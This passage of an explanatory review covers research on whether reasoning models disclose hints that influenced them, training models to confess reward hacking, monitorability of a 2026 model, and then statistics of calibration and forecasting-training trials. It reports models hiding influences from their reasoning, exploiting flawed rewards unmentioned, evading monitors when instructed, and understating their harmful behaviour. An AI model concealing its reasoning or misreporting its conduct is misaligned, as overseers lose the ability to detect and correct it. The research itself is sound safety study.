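| Balanced accuracy | 65% | 50% |
| G-mean | 60% | 0% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the mention rate and the share of unaffected answers without a false admission, which are 40% and 90% here. G-mean is the square root of their product. The first two measures give a perfect score to a model that says the hint affected every answer, so a study of training also needs one of the others.

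### How often models mention the hint

*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) is the best-known hint test, and it put six kinds of hint in questions on academic subjects. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length doesn't show that an explanation is complete.

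The Anthropic team also looked at whether reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers could improve disclosure, since a model that relies more on its written steps might leave less out of them. Young describes the gains as modest and says they levelled off. When the reward instead taught models to exploit hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions. The hints changed about 29% of the answers. Mention rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The low figures for the two earlier models therefore don't hold for reasoning models in general. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did.

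How often models mentioned a hint also depended on the kind of hint. Across all 12 models, the reasoning mentioned hints about the user's opinion 53.9% of the time. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model's mention rate therefore means little without a description of the hints.

A user who sees only the final answer learns much less than one who also sees the reasoning. A keyword count found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement. But final answers are usually much shorter than the reasoning, so they would contain fewer keywords even if the models suppressed nothing.

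### What the hint test can miss

Like other faithfulness tests, this one covers only the influences researchers thought to vary, so a model could pass without ever reporting its bias toward whichever option comes first.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a mention. Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 answers and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. In the doughnut example, the model's original reasoning mentions the user's opinion but doesn't say that the opinion changed the answer. Hase and Potts incorrectly describe this reasoning as not mentioning the opinion.

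Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, therefore counted only reasoning that recorded a decision to tailor the answer. They asked 15 open models about disputed matters, such as a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and included clues to the user's views. The clues were either summaries or raw material, such as emails or browsing history. Each clue appeared either in the user's message or in a search tool's results.

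All 15 models recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the user's views from raw material or when the clue came through a tool. With identical wording, the gap between clues in the user's message and clues from a tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points. Most hint tests put the hint in the user's message, so they may overstate how truthfully assistants that read people's files report their reasoning.

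Some of these answers may have matched the user's views by coincidence, in which case the reasoning left nothing out. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by including only questions on which the model took no firm position when it was given no clue.

Finally, a model can easily follow a hint without any reasoning. On a long task that it can't do without writing out the steps, the written reasoning may reveal more than these tests suggest.

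### Training on constructed explanations

A developer who wants to train a model to explain itself needs examples of true explanations. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, constructed some by experiment. They asked two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, to classify short texts, then blanked out one word at a time to see how much it mattered. If $p(\hat{y}\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives its chosen label to text $x$, and $x_{-w}$ is the text without word $w$, then

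$$\text{influence of } w = p(\hat{y}\mid x) - p(\hat{y}\mid x_{-w})$$

Suppose a model assigns a 95% probability to "I hate waking up early" being negative, but only 40% when "hate" is removed. The influence of "hate" is the difference, 0.55, and if no other word has more influence, "hate" becomes the correct explanation. The researchers trained each model on 50,000 such examples, mixed with some of its original training data so that it would keep its other skills.

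The model had to explain its label by naming the most important word, blanking it out, or changing it so that the label would change. An explanation passed if the edit did change the model's label. The table gives the share of explanations that passed before and after training for the larger model.

| | Sentiment | Logical relation | News topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 14% → 26% | 18% → 30% | 19% → 28% |
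| Blank it out | 11% → 20% | 32% → 31% | 15% → 27% |
| Change it | 30% → 60% | 24% → 19% | 5% → 42% |

Training the models on the correct labels instead did not produce these gains, so practice at the task doesn't explain them.

The scores after training look low because even a perfect explanation would often fail this test. In "I hate this awful bus", for example, blanking out "hate" leaves "awful", so the label stays negative. On sentiment, the constructed examples passed only 30% of the time when the model had to name or blank out a word, so the trained model's 26% was close to the maximum achievable with a single word.

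The skill only partly carried over to new tasks. After learning to name words in sentiment questions, the model improved by 7 percentage points on logical relations and 4 on news topics, about half the gain from direct training. It struggled on new tasks with the other two forms of explanation, but learning one form often helped with the others.

The model named words that suited the task, such as "hate" and "love" for sentiment and "Iraq" and "Google" for news. Doi and colleagues take this as a sign of a general ability rather than a fixed trick. But someone who had never seen the model could also guess that "hate" makes a sentence negative. The researchers would have to train a second model on the same examples and find that it predicted the first model's influential words less accurately than the first model did, to show that the first had learned about itself.

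### Teaching a model to say when it exploits a reward

Turpin and colleagues tried to train Llama 3.1 8B to disclose when it relied on hints before it learned to exploit them. They used seven kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers.

The researchers first collected questions on which a hint changed the model's answer. They took the reasoning the model had written without the hint and had Claude 4 Sonnet edit it to end with the hinted answer and say that the hint was the reason. For questions where the hint had made no difference, they used ordinary reasoning. They then trained the model on these examples, which covered only two of the seven kinds of hint.

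The researchers then trained the model by reinforcement learning with a deliberately flawed reward. On 90% of the questions, the model earned the reward only if it gave the wrong answer the hint suggested. The researchers compared this model with one that had no preparation and one trained to ignore hints. The table gives results for the five kinds of hint that the preparation didn't include.

| | Mentions the hint | Undetected influence |
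|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 8% → 11% | 9% → 88% |
| Trained to ignore hints | 4% → 1% | 2.5% → 99% |
| Trained to mention hints | 43% → 94% | 6% → 6% |

The arrows show the change from before training on the flawed reward to after it. All three models ended up following the hints at least 99% of the time, so the preparation made the exploitation visible but did not prevent it. Teaching a model to ignore hints worked best before the flawed reward was introduced. It worked worst afterwards because training on the flawed reward undid that lesson, and the model had also learned not to mention hints.

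The rise from 43% to 94% may be weak evidence of self-knowledge. The flawed reward depended only on the answer, but an attempt that began by mentioning the hint was probably more likely to end with the hinted answer and earn the reward. Training could have made mentioning hints routine for that reason alone. Balanced accuracy on the new hints started at 68%, peaked at 77% during reinforcement learning and later fell to 57%, when the model was mentioning the hint almost every time. Those mentions were accurate in this experiment because the model was by then following nearly every hint, but the same habit would produce many false alarms in ordinary use.

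The admissions also became less useful. Early ones often named the answer the model would have given without the hint. Later ones tended to be stock sentences such as "I notice I have a hint that the correct answer is C", which don't show whether the hint affected the answer.

The researchers also tested three kinds of hint that neither training stage had included. The prepared model followed these hints 72% of the time and mentioned them in 74% of those cases. Undetected influence was 15%, compared with 63% without preparation. This is a better test of transfer, although the new hints still resembled the old ones. Preparation lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 73% to 70%. After training with the flawed reward, accuracy was 63% with preparation and 65% without.

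### Confessions in a separate report

*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes an OpenAI method, published by Joglekar and colleagues in 2025, in which the model first answers and then writes a separate confession. The reward for an honest confession doesn't depend on how well the model did the task.

This separation gives the model an incentive to confess. Suppose a model can earn 1 point for a program that passes its tests and 1 point for an honest report, and that it has cheated on the tests. If confessing made it lose the point for the program, it would earn 1 point whether it confessed or kept quiet. With separate rewards, it earns 2 points for confessing and only 1 for keeping quiet.

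The arithmetic assumes the grader can recognise an honest report. Suppose the grader finds 40% of real faults and marks a report as correct only when it matches what the grader found. Confessing to a real fault then earns 0.4 points on average and denying it earns 0.6, so training would favour denial. A grader that accepted every confession would encourage the model to confess to faults it hadn't committed.

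According to *Split Personality Training*, the trained models rarely failed to report misbehaviour. This result is encouraging and corresponds to a high mention rate in the hint test, but readers also need to know how often the models reported misbehaviour that had not happened. The training also changes the same network that does the model's ordinary tasks, so it could in theory make the model worse at them.

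In research on a related method, which *Split Personality Training* also cites, models that had learned to admit factual mistakes on simple questions became more willing to reveal hidden goals that researchers had given them. The researchers knew these goals in advance, so they could check the admissions. The result suggests that learning to admit one kind of fault can make a model more willing to admit others.

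### Training without knowing the true cause

Nobody knows what produced most of a model's answers, so developers have to reward a proxy for truthful reporting. Doi and colleagues used the effect of blanking out a word, Turpin and colleagues used planted hints, and OpenAI used a grade for the model's confession. A model could satisfy any of these without reporting its real reasons, by naming the word anyone would expect, mentioning every hint it sees, or confessing only to faults a grader is likely to find.

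Grading a model's reasoning more strictly can make the reasoning less informative, so it isn't a safe solution. Rewarding the model for accurate accounts of its reasoning is less risky than penalising it for unwelcome ones, provided that the developer can tell which accounts are accurate.

One improvement is to include possible influences that didn't change the answer and penalise the model for naming them. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted a word or an opinion into each question. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and a model says that he did it to be helpful. If the question says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model may say that he wanted to take the credit. The model's explanation earned a reward of 1 if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or left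 out one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise. The insertion changed the answer in half the examples, so always mentioning it would earn no more than never mentioning it.

Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model raised the correlation between what influenced its answers and what its explanations mentioned from about zero to 0.54 for inserted words and 0.66 for opinions. If false mentions and omissions were equally common, 0.66 would mean that the explanation was right about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The gains carried over to new sets of questions. But when Cheah and colleagues trained the model on inserted words and tested it on opinions, the correlation was only 0.18, and a second model showed no such transfer.

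The paper reports identical correlations on opinions for this method and a different one (0.664 and 0.607 for the two models), so one pair may be a copying mistake. Before training, the researchers identified which insertions mattered, and they didn't update the list afterwards. A model's score could have risen partly because its answers changed to fit the old list. Explanations also became shorter, especially when they didn't mention the insertion. This lowers the risk of a false mention but gives the reader less information.

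### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer

Hase and Potts obtained stronger results with larger models. They gave a model a question with a hint, then had a second model, the simulator, read its reasoning and predict what the first model would answer without the hint. They counted the reasoning as faithful if the prediction was right. Otherwise, the first model rewrote its reasoning to state the hint's influence correctly, with up to ten attempts. They then trained the first model to produce the successful versions and avoid the failed ones, and repeated the process for up to six rounds.

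When asked the doughnut question after training, gpt-oss-120b reasoned that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer yes. It then wrote that it would change its response to fit the user's view. The model still deferred to the user, but a reader could now see that it was doing so.

The rise from 12% to 87% was measured on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. False alarms stayed below 3%, so the model had not simply learned to say that every hint influenced its answer. The table gives G-mean for Qwen3 models on questions about academic subjects.

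| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 235 billion parameters, hints for an answer | 34% | 72% |
| 235 billion parameters, new kinds of hint | 35% | 70% |
| 4 billion parameters, new kinds of hint | 35% | 61% |
| 235 billion parameters, hints against an answer | 53% | 57% |

The larger model was no more informative than the smaller one before training, but training improved it more. In a separate test, a model trained on academic questions improved by 28 to 47 points on three new sets of questions, including medical ones. Accuracy usually fell by only one or two points. Hase and Potts' method raised G-mean by 27 points. They also tried Turpin and colleagues' method, which raised it by 5.

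The clearest failure, in the last row, was with hints against an answer, such as a programmer's comment marking it as incorrect. These hints changed the large model's answers almost as often as the others did (18% of the time, compared with 22%), but training on them barely improved its reports. The researchers suspect that models have trouble with negation.

The simulator's predictions also improved only slightly, by about 2 points on average, when the researchers changed the question itself, for example by asking about a mixture of gases instead of minerals. On two of four sets of questions, the improvement came from more predictable answers rather than more informative reasoning. Training on hints didn't help with these questions either. A developer would probably have to train a model on many kinds of influence to get honest reports about them.

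### Leading models in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has lower "monitorability" than GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well a reader can detect a model's behaviour from what it writes, so reasoning can be incomplete and still reveal what matters. Astra has more control over what appears in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. The model's system card calls the change a "substantial decrease", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

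OpenAI says its findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to avoid detection, so they describe what Astra can do more than what it usually does. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may behave better, but if the flags depended partly on its reasoning, less revealing reasoning could also have lowered the count.

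The design of future models could matter more than training. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, networks that run the same layers repeatedly and can therefore do more computation without producing any text. Several safety experts told the magazine they feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all, though they weren't necessarily worried about Astra's own reasoning. If that happened, training could still produce a written explanation, but only after the fact, like OpenAI's confessions.

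Current models are poor at reporting on themselves when they have no reasoning to consult. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared how models said they would behave in described situations with how they actually behaved. The correlation was 0.04 when researchers asked directly and 0.22 when the models chose between two situations. Asking about AI assistants in general gave 0.16, so the models' answers seem to have been more accurate about assistants as a group than about themselves. The models also understated their harmful behaviour, by 19 percentage points on average and by 42 on one set of tests. Models may be better at saying what influenced an answer they just gave than at predicting their behaviour, but these results are a reason to check their accounts against what they do.

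## How to tell a real gain from chance or an easier test

A perfectly calibrated person who answers 20 questions will seem miscalibrated by about 7 percentage points on average, just by chance. Chance can also make a useless course look effective, particularly if an employer sends only the worst scorers on it. Easier questions in the second test, or weak performers dropping out, can have the same effect. Random assignment and longer tests remove most of these problems, but they can't replace the scores of people who drop out.

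### How noisy a short test is

Suppose a woman gives 20 answers at 80% confidence, and each really does have an 80% chance of being right. She should get 16 right, but she could easily get 14 or 18. The standard error, which is the typical size of the gap that luck produces, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{20}} = 0.089$$

or about 9 percentage points. In two tests out of five, her score will be at least 10 points away from 80%.

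Good and bad luck cancel out when a researcher averages confidence bias over many people, because bias can be positive or negative. They don't cancel out in miscalibration, which ignores the direction of the gap. If 1,000 perfectly calibrated people each answered 20 such questions, their average bias would be close to zero, but their average miscalibration would be 0.07. Testing more people wouldn't lower that figure, but giving each person 100 questions would lower it to 0.03. A study with a 20-question test before a course and a 100-question test afterwards would therefore show miscalibration falling by more than half, even if nobody had learned anything.

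Short tests can also understate a real gain. Someone who says 80% and is right 65% of the time has a true miscalibration of 0.15, and the average measured on 20-question tests would be about 0.16. If training made her perfectly calibrated, the average on the same tests would still be about 0.07, so the measured gain would be about 0.09 rather than 0.15.

The squared calibration error that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff used has the same problem. On 200 questions, a perfectly calibrated person who uses six confidence levels from 50 to 100% would average an error of about 0.005. Their trained subjects reached that figure, so they had almost no room left to improve on this measure. This may partly explain why the later training sessions seemed to add so little.

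### The same problem in language models

Expected calibration error measures the gap in each bin separately, so each bin is in effect a small test. The table shows the average result for a perfectly calibrated model, for which the correct result is always zero, when its answers are spread evenly over five confidence levels from 50 to 90%.

| Number of answers | All in one bin | Five bins |
|---|---|---|
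| 100 | 0.035 | 0.075 |
| 500 | 0.016 | 0.034 |
| 5,000 | 0.005 | 0.011 |

Using fewer bins reduces this upward bias, but opposite errors in the same bin can then cancel out. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, uses ten equal-width bins and warns that the results are sensitive to this choice.

*The Confidence Trap* (2026) shows the effect of test size on real data. The researchers repeatedly drew samples from 771 test items. The average calibration error was 0.263 with 50 items and 0.240 with 500, while the standard deviation across samples fell from 0.038 to 0.008. The 0.008 understates how much results would vary between independent tests, because any two samples of 500 from this set share at least 229 items. The average fell only a little because the model was badly calibrated, and chance inflates the measured error most when the true error is small.

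For that reason, the upward bias can differ between models even on the same questions, as *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) points out. It proposes estimating the part due to luck and subtracting it. For squared error, the corrected figure for a group of $n_k$ answers with stated confidence $f_k$ and share right $o_k$ is

$$(f_k - o_k)^2 - \frac{o_k(1-o_k)}{n_k - 1}$$

If a model says 80% on 20 answers and gets 14 right, the squared gap is 0.0100. Subtracting the correction of 0.0111 leaves about −0.001, so these answers are no evidence of miscalibration. Estimates for a perfectly calibrated model must sometimes fall below zero to average zero, even though the true error can't be negative. Meteorologists had already worked out the same correction for weather forecasts, according to *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020).

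Absolute gaps have no equally simple formula, so researchers simulate many new sets of outcomes, measure how much luck raises the score on average, and subtract that amount. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) recommends corrected estimates for testing whether a model is calibrated, because tests using uncorrected estimates reject well-calibrated models too often.

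Another approach is to change the bins. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that estimates were less biased when bins held equal numbers of answers than when they had equal widths. Its "sweep" method keeps adding bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next, and it helped most with small samples. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses this method for all its calibration results, but many other studies still use the ordinary estimate.

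None of this casts doubt on large effects, such as the fall from 0.37 to 0.03 that Damani and colleagues reported for their model. But on a few hundred questions, the difference between 0.03 and 0.05 could easily be luck.

### How many people a trial needs

A common rule gives the number of people a trial needs in each of two groups:

$$n \text{ per group} = \frac{16 \times \text{SD}^2}{\text{difference}^2}$$

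SD is the standard deviation of people's scores, and the difference is the gap between the group averages that the researcher wants to detect. With 16 in the formula, the trial has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant result if the true difference is that large. The table applies the rule to the standardised scores that Chang and colleagues report for the forecasting tournament.

| | Difference | SD | Needed per group | Untrained and trained groups |
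|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, probability training | 0.12 | 0.26 | 75 | 152 and 119 |
| Year 2 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 44 | 194 and 205 |
| Year 3 | 0.09 | 0.275 | 150 | 116 and 97 |
| Year 4 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 204 | 131 and 102 |

The first two years had more than enough people to detect an effect reliably, but the last two had too few. Even if the true effects were as large as the observed ones, year 3 had about a 66% chance of a significant result and year 4 about 57%. Both results were significant, but a small trial usually reaches significance only when chance has raised its estimate, so the true effects in those years may have been smaller than observed.

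A researcher planning a new trial should calculate the sample size from the smallest gain that would justify the cost of the course, not from the gain that somebody else found. Detecting a gain half as large requires four times as many people.

Longer tests reduce the number of people a trial needs, but only up to a point. For example, a researcher might want to detect a change of 0.04 in confidence bias when people's true biases have a standard deviation of 0.10. If each person answers 20 questions at about 80% confidence, luck raises the standard deviation of the scores to 0.13, and the trial needs 180 people per group. With 100 questions each, it needs 116 people per group. Even an endless test would require 100 people per group, because their true biases would still differ.

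### Random error can look like overconfidence

In the examples so far, luck affects only whether an answer is right, but people are also inconsistent in the numbers they give. For example, a receptionist forecasts whether patients will turn up for 200 appointments. Half the patients have a 60% chance of coming and half have an 80% chance, and she correctly senses each patient's chance. But she states the number she has in mind only half the time, while a quarter of her forecasts are 20 points too high and a quarter 20 points too low.

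| She says | Appointments | Patients who come |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25 | 60% |
| 60% | 75 | 67% |
| 80% | 75 | 73% |
| 100% | 25 | 80% |

She seems very overconfident when she says 100% and very underconfident when she says 40%. Yet her forecasts average 70%, and 70% of the patients come.

In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) used this kind of random error to explain why two lines of research had reached opposite conclusions. Researchers who grouped judgements by the true probability of the event usually found underconfidence, while those who grouped them by the stated probability, as calibration studies do, usually found overconfidence. Accurate judgement combined with random error can produce both results. The underconfidence arises because the probability scale has ends, so a forecast for an event with a 95% chance can be at most 5 points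 too high but far too low.

On a two-choice quiz, random error in reported confidence can even produce overconfidence on average, because nobody can sensibly report less than 50%. Someone who guesses every answer, reporting 50% confidence half the time and 60% the other half, averages 55% confidence but gets 50% right.

This affects which training would help. Warning the receptionist about overconfidence would lower all her forecasts, although they are already right on average. Learning to give similar patients similar numbers would help her more. Satopää and colleagues found that tournament training mainly reduced noise, which suggests that such a gain is possible.

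But some overconfidence remains after researchers correct for random error. *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?* (2000) was a direct critique of Erev and colleagues' paper. Random error also can't easily explain the intelligence analysts' results. If the analysts had only been inconsistent about how wide to make their 90% ranges, about half the ranges would have been wide enough or too wide. That half alone would have brought the share of ranges containing the true figure to about 45%, but the actual share was about 38%.

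### Why the worst scorers improve anyway

Employers want to train the people with the worst scores because they need it most. These people have usually had bad luck as well as poor judgement, and their luck is unlikely to be as bad next time, so their scores would probably improve even without training. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Suppose 1,000 perfectly calibrated employees each answer 20 questions at 80% confidence, and their employer sends everyone who gets 14 or fewer right to a course. About 196 people will be sent, and because they averaged 67% right, they will look overconfident by 13 points. On another such test they will average 80% and no longer look overconfident, even if the course taught them nothing.

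In reality some of the worst scorers are overconfident, so only part of the excess disappears. If $r$ is the correlation between people's scores on two such tests without training, the expected change is

$$\text{expected improvement} = (1-r) \times (\text{group's first score} - \text{overall average})$$

If scores on two tests have a correlation of 0.5, a group that scored 13 points worse than average on the first would improve by 6 or 7 points on the second without any help. An employer can allow for this by training a random half of the worst scorers and comparing them with the other half. If that isn't possible, a second test before the course gives a fairer starting point than the test used to pick people.

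The same thing happens in reverse to the best scorers. A developer who trains ten versions of a model and keeps the one with the lowest calibration error should expect it to do worse on new questions.

### Easier questions, better timing and missing people

The tournament's standardised scores allow for people choosing easy questions. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, give the formula:

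$$\text{standardised score} = \frac{\text{person's Brier score} - \text{average on that question}}{\text{SD on that question}}$$

One forecaster might get a Brier score of 0.12 on an easy question where the average is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.10. Another might get 0.45 on a hard question where the average is 0.60 and the standard deviation is 0.30. The first has the better Brier score, since lower is better, but the standardised scores are +0.2 and −0.5, so the second did better relative to other forecasters.

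Standardised scores have limits. Strong forecasters look average on a question that attracts only strong forecasters. The average score is zero by definition, so if everyone takes the same course and improves equally, their standardised scores won't change.

Item response models go further by estimating people's skill and the difficulty of the questions together. Test designers developed them for exams in which people answer different questions. In a common version,

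$$P(\text{right answer}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the person's skill, $b$ is the question's difficulty and $a$ is how sharply the question separates stronger people from weaker ones. If $a$ is 1, someone who gets 73% right on questions with a difficulty of −1 has a skill of 0. Someone who gets only 62% right on questions with a difficulty of 1 has a skill of about 1.5. To put both sets of questions on one scale, researchers need some people who have answered questions from each, or some other link between them. For forecasts, they replace right and wrong answers with a measure of accuracy, and they can add the date of the forecast because events become easier to predict as they approach.

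Hauenstein and colleagues used such a model to challenge the tournament's main result. In *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2024), they reanalysed its first two years and accounted for influences other than skill, such as which questions people chose and when they forecast. In the best-fitting models, the effects of training and teamwork on skill shrank, largely disappeared or in some cases reversed.

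In *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, Mellers replies that choosing questions and timing forecasts well are skills an accurate forecaster must have. She proposes running a new tournament with her critics in which everyone answers the same questions within the same period.

That tournament would settle more than further analysis of the old data. Random assignment makes it likely that training improved the scores, but the two sides disagree about what people learned. Training that leads people to choose questions they understand is useful to an agency only if it lets them choose. If training also led people to forecast at better times, adjusting for timing removes part of its effect. Satopää and colleagues compared forecasts made 30 days before each outcome became known and still found a gain, so timing probably doesn't explain all of it.

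Neither standardised scores nor item response models correct for people dropping out. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25, losing the worst fifth of a group improves its average by 0.09, which equals the entire difference in the tournament's third year. Researchers therefore have to keep testing people who drop out and count them in the group they were assigned to. If some people still can't be tested, researchers can calculate how badly those people would have to score to cancel the result, as Campos and colleagues did for business owners missing from their study in Togo.

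### A one-hour test of forecasting skill

Forecasting skill is fairly stable. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2023) describes past accuracy as the best predictor of future accuracy. But establishing someone's accuracy takes time. Atanasov and Himmelstein recommend at least 100 questions over six to nine months where resources allow.

Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* that a much shorter test, which takes one hour, explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy (a correlation of about 0.87). It combines reasoning tasks with forecasts of real events. The top 20% of people who took it forecast about as accurately as known superforecasters. Two-thirds of the superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile, so an employer who used that cut-off would miss about a third of them.

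The main study had 1,194 participants and seven weekly surveys. *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency* (Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues) reports 32 forecasting questions, divided into six sets, while *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports 36. Each question asked about a future figure, such as the annual change in US food prices. Participants gave five estimates in increasing order, which together showed how likely they thought different values were. Under a plan registered in advance, the researchers used results from the second, fourth and sixth surveys to predict the accuracy of forecasts in the first and seventh.

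Merkle and colleagues found a correlation of 0.67 between the reasoning tasks and forecasting accuracy, so the tasks alone explain about 45% of the variance in accuracy. One of the most informative tasks tests whether people neglect denominators, for example by preferring 9 winning tickets in 100 to 1 in 10. In a pilot with 170 people, a 17-minute selection of tasks predicted accuracy nearly as well as the full 103-minute set (correlations of 0.61 and 0.70).

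A related questionnaire checks whether people's probabilities obey basic rules, such as never rating "rain and wind" as more likely than "rain". Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025), in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, found that people who scored higher on it made more accurate forecasts in three tournaments.

These results show that the test can rank people, but not that it can measure what they learn from a course. If a course improved everyone's forecasts equally, the ranking would stay the same and the test would predict accuracy as well as before. The reasoning tasks are also a poor measure of progress. An hour of forecasting advice is unlikely to change scores on vocabulary and pattern puzzles. A lesson on denominators could raise scores on the task that tests them without improving forecasts.

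The forecasting questions are more promising. Setti and colleagues found that the questions' measured properties were reasonably stable over about a month, and that their item response model estimated skill with less uncertainty than ordinary scores did. People could also take a different set of questions after training. But each error is scored relative to how much the figure has varied in the past, so an unusually turbulent month would make everyone look worse. A study of training would still need an untrained group, and researchers would have to wait for the outcomes.

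Giving the test before a course begins could be very useful, because adjusting for an earlier score that has a correlation of $r$ with the final one multiplies the number of people a trial needs by $1-r^2$. If the test explained 75% of the variance in final scores in a training trial too, a trial that needed 204 people per group would need about 51.

### What a convincing trial would look like

A good trial would randomly assign people to the course or to an equally long lesson on something else, such as spreadsheets. Half of each group would take version A of the test first and version B afterwards, and the other half would do the reverse, so a difference in difficulty between the versions wouldn't look like learning.

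The trial needs tasks with opposite initial biases, scored separately, as in Kelly and Mandel's study. A researcher can choose these tasks with a small pilot. The researcher should also score discrimination. The table shows how different kinds of learning would change the scores, compared with the untrained group.

| What people learned | Overconfident task | Underconfident task | Discrimination |
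|---|---|---|---|
| To state lower confidence | Better calibrated | Worse calibrated | Little change |
| To recognise their doubtful answers | Better calibrated | Better calibrated | Improves |
| Nothing | No change | No change | No change |

More consistent use of numbers could also improve discrimination. The researcher could check for this by repeating a few questions some weeks later and seeing whether people give similar probabilities both times.

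Measuring discrimination reliably takes a long test. For someone who gets 80% of answers right and has an AUROC of 0.70, a 20-question test has a standard error of about 0.14, so the measured AUROC could easily fall anywhere from chance to nearly perfect. With 200 questions, the standard error is about 0.04.

The questions after the course should cover subjects the course didn't use, and some should come from the participants' own work. For example, a buyer could forecast whether suppliers will deliver on time. Everyone should take the test again after six months, without another lesson or a reminder of the advice.

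A larger trial could also compare parts of a course. *Forecasting Training Survey* (Barker, Karger and colleagues, 2025) asked people to predict how much different training modules would improve forecasting accuracy, as part of a study of the modules' effects. Each extra module needs its own group of perhaps 100 to 200 people, so testing all ten parts of CHAMPS KNOW separately would take well over 1,000 people.

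With language models, a developer can train identical copies on the same questions with different rewards. One run per reward isn't enough, because two runs with the same reward can also give different results. The developer should repeat each run several times and compare the difference in results between rewards with the variation between repeats.
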